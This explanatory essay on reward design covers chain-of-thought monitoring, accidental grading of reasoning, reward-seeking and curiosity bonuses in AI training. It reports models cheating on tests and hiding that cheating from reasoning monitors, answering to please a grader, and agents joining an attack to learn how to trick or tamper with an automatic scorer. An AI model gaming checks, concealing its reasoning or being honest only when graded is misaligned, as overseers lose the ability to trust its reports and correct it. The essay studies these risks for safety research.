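Researchers knew that GPT-OSS intended to cheat because it wrote this in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model produces before its answer. This makes the chain of thought a valuable warning sign, but rewarding it could make it less reliable, because a model whose reasoning affects its score will learn to write reasoning that scores well.

Suppose a model cheats in two attempts at a task and passes the test both times, but its reasoning mentions the cheating in only one of them. A grader that looks only at the result gives each attempt 1. Both rewards equal the average, so the update changes nothing. Now suppose the grader also reads the reasoning and deducts 0.5 if it mentions the cheating. The rewards are then 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. The update makes the model less likely to mention cheating in its reasoning, but the model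 cheats as often as before.

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for reasoning that contained plans to cheat, it learned to leave out the plans but often cheated anyway.

Developers can grade reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training, and that the error also affected two earlier models. OpenAI found similar mistakes in the training of several of its own models. It said it had found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It also said it still aims to avoid grading chains of thought.

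OpenAI's evidence was that access to the reasoning had not noticeably changed the graders' scores, and that a standard measure of how well a model's reasoning reveals its behaviour had stayed roughly constant. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, accepts most of this in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* but describes a case that both checks would miss. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model had mentioned an unwanted goal in 0.1% of those, that would be 15 attempts in every million (the review gives 150, apparently an arithmetic error). A grader that marked down only these attempts could teach the model to keep quiet about its goals without changing anything else. The reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training made the models hide something of this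 kind.

The review points out that rewards can change a model's reasoning even when the grader sees only the answer, because the same network writes both. Golechha and colleagues saw some models work towards an honest solution in their reasoning and then cheat in their answer, although the reward for reasoning covered only its format. This happened more often when a stronger penalty kept the model close to its original version.

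Methods such as Quiet-STaR and RLP reward a thought for how much it helps to predict the words that follow. A blunt thought earns as much as a polite one if both raise the probability of the next word equally, so training doesn't push the model to make its thoughts look good, or to make them honest or readable. A checklist for novel associations, like the one Singh and colleagues used, would be riskier if designers applied it to a model's reasoning. The model would learn to reason in a way that looks imaginative, which would make it harder to tell from the text how it had reached its answer.

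### Investigating without being curious

A reward for discovery could also lead a system to make real discoveries and still cause trouble, if the system came to value discovery more than what people want from it. Some people hope instead that a curious AI would keep humans around because they are interesting. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks both sides should first ask whether a capable AI would be curious at all.

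Soares separates curious behaviour from the drive to be curious. People avoid danger partly because they fear death, but a machine without fear could work out that it should avoid a truck because it can't fetch the coffee if the truck hits it. Similarly, a machine that wants to achieve something difficult has to notice what surprises it and investigate until it understands. It can do this because the knowledge is useful, even if it has no drive to learn and doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Soares adds that even a truly curious machine would probably find more efficient ways to satisfy its curiosity than keeping people around.

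A reasonable objection is that a learner must be capable before it can plan an investigation, and it may need a reward for exploring to become capable. Results from the game *Montezuma's Revenge* support this. Agents did far better with a novelty bonus than without one, and one agent's score collapsed when its designers phased the bonus out. These agents had not learned to explore as a means to any other goal.

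Large language models fit Soares's argument better. In the potion game, Gemini learned nearly every recipe although nobody rewarded it for learning. GPT-5 settled for one easy recipe, perhaps because nothing in the game gave it a reason to find the others.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an inquiry by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The agents most often said they had joined the attack to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Greenblatt does not link their behaviour to any intrinsic reward, and their stated reason fits Soares's view of investigation as a means to an end.

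### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Steven Byrnes worries about a broad class of rewards that depend only on what a system visibly does, which he calls "behaviorist". In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. Designers want to penalise lying itself, but the two are the same in practice because the program can apply the penalty only when somebody or something detects the lie.

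Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for lying and a penalty of 5 for getting caught. If p is the chance of getting caught, the expected reward for lying is 1 − 5p, which is positive whenever p is below 20%. The agent can respond by becoming honest or by becoming harder to catch, and the reward can reinforce either one. Byrnes expects advanced agents to learn to become harder to catch, and eventually to conceal plans far more serious than a lie.

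Byrnes names curiosity and novelty rewards as rare cases in AI where the reward depends on what is going on inside the learner. In the intrinsic curiosity module, for example, the reward depends on the agent's own predictions. He thinks human compassion also relies on such rewards, as in his account of rewards for a thought alone.

A reward based on a learner's internal state can still be unsafe. Prediction-error bonuses led agents to watch the noisy television, and confidence rewards made language models more confident in wrong answers. If a reward for honest thoughts relied on a program that reads a network's internal activity, training could change that activity to score well with the program, much as it can change a visible chain of thought. Byrnes himself says the field needs new theory before anyone can choose a safe reward of this kind.

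### Whether reward becomes the goal

Byrnes's worry and the delusion box both concern agents that pursue reward. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training with a reward doesn't automatically produce such an agent. In his view, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the trained system may care about something other than reward or have only a set of habits.

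The update in the playroom example shows what he means. The reward changes the scores of the possible answers and then has no further role, so the policy can improve without representing the reward. Byrnes gives a human example in which learned values conflict with reward. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be rewarding.

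*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent whose behaviour supports Turner's view. Its designers rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to look for coins. Yudelson and Ivanov's models are further evidence, because in unfamiliar tasks they often missed easy ways to raise their score that an agent determined to get reward would have looked for.

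But Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, also found that training can push a model towards pursuing reward. When they asked one partly trained model for a random odd number, and a stray note indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, it answered 4. To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, a grader rewards one style of code while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers a different style. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The measure is

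grader gap = share of answers in a style when the grader rewards it − share in the same style when the grader rewards the alternative

If a model uses the style in 80% of answers in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that always obeyed the user over the grader would have a negative gap.

The researchers applied the test at several points in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training continued, while the gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a GPT-OSS model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, the average gap for one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

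Turner's claim still holds as a warning against assuming that reward is the goal, but these results show that reward, or the grader's approval, can come to guide a model's choices. Højmark and colleagues don't try to determine whether such a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their result on honesty is also close to what Byrnes fears, since a model that is honest only when it expects a grader to reward honesty may stop being honest when it expects no grading.

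Training with a curiosity bonus could give a system a taste for new things, a habit of exploring, or a tendency to pursue the bonus. Barto and Şimşek's playroom learner kept repeating actions long after the reward for them had gone, which looks like habit. Researchers could run a version of the grader test on two copies of a system trained to make discoveries, telling one that the grader rewards new findings and the other that it rewards routine work. A system that values discovery for its own sake should keep exploring in both cases.

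The answer might be hard to trust, though. Højmark and colleagues mostly gave their models new beliefs about fictional graders, and Jose and Stastny found that documents are good at adding new associations. But a system long rewarded for discovery would already associate discovery with reward, and the documents would have to override that association. A copy that kept exploring might not have believed the documents.
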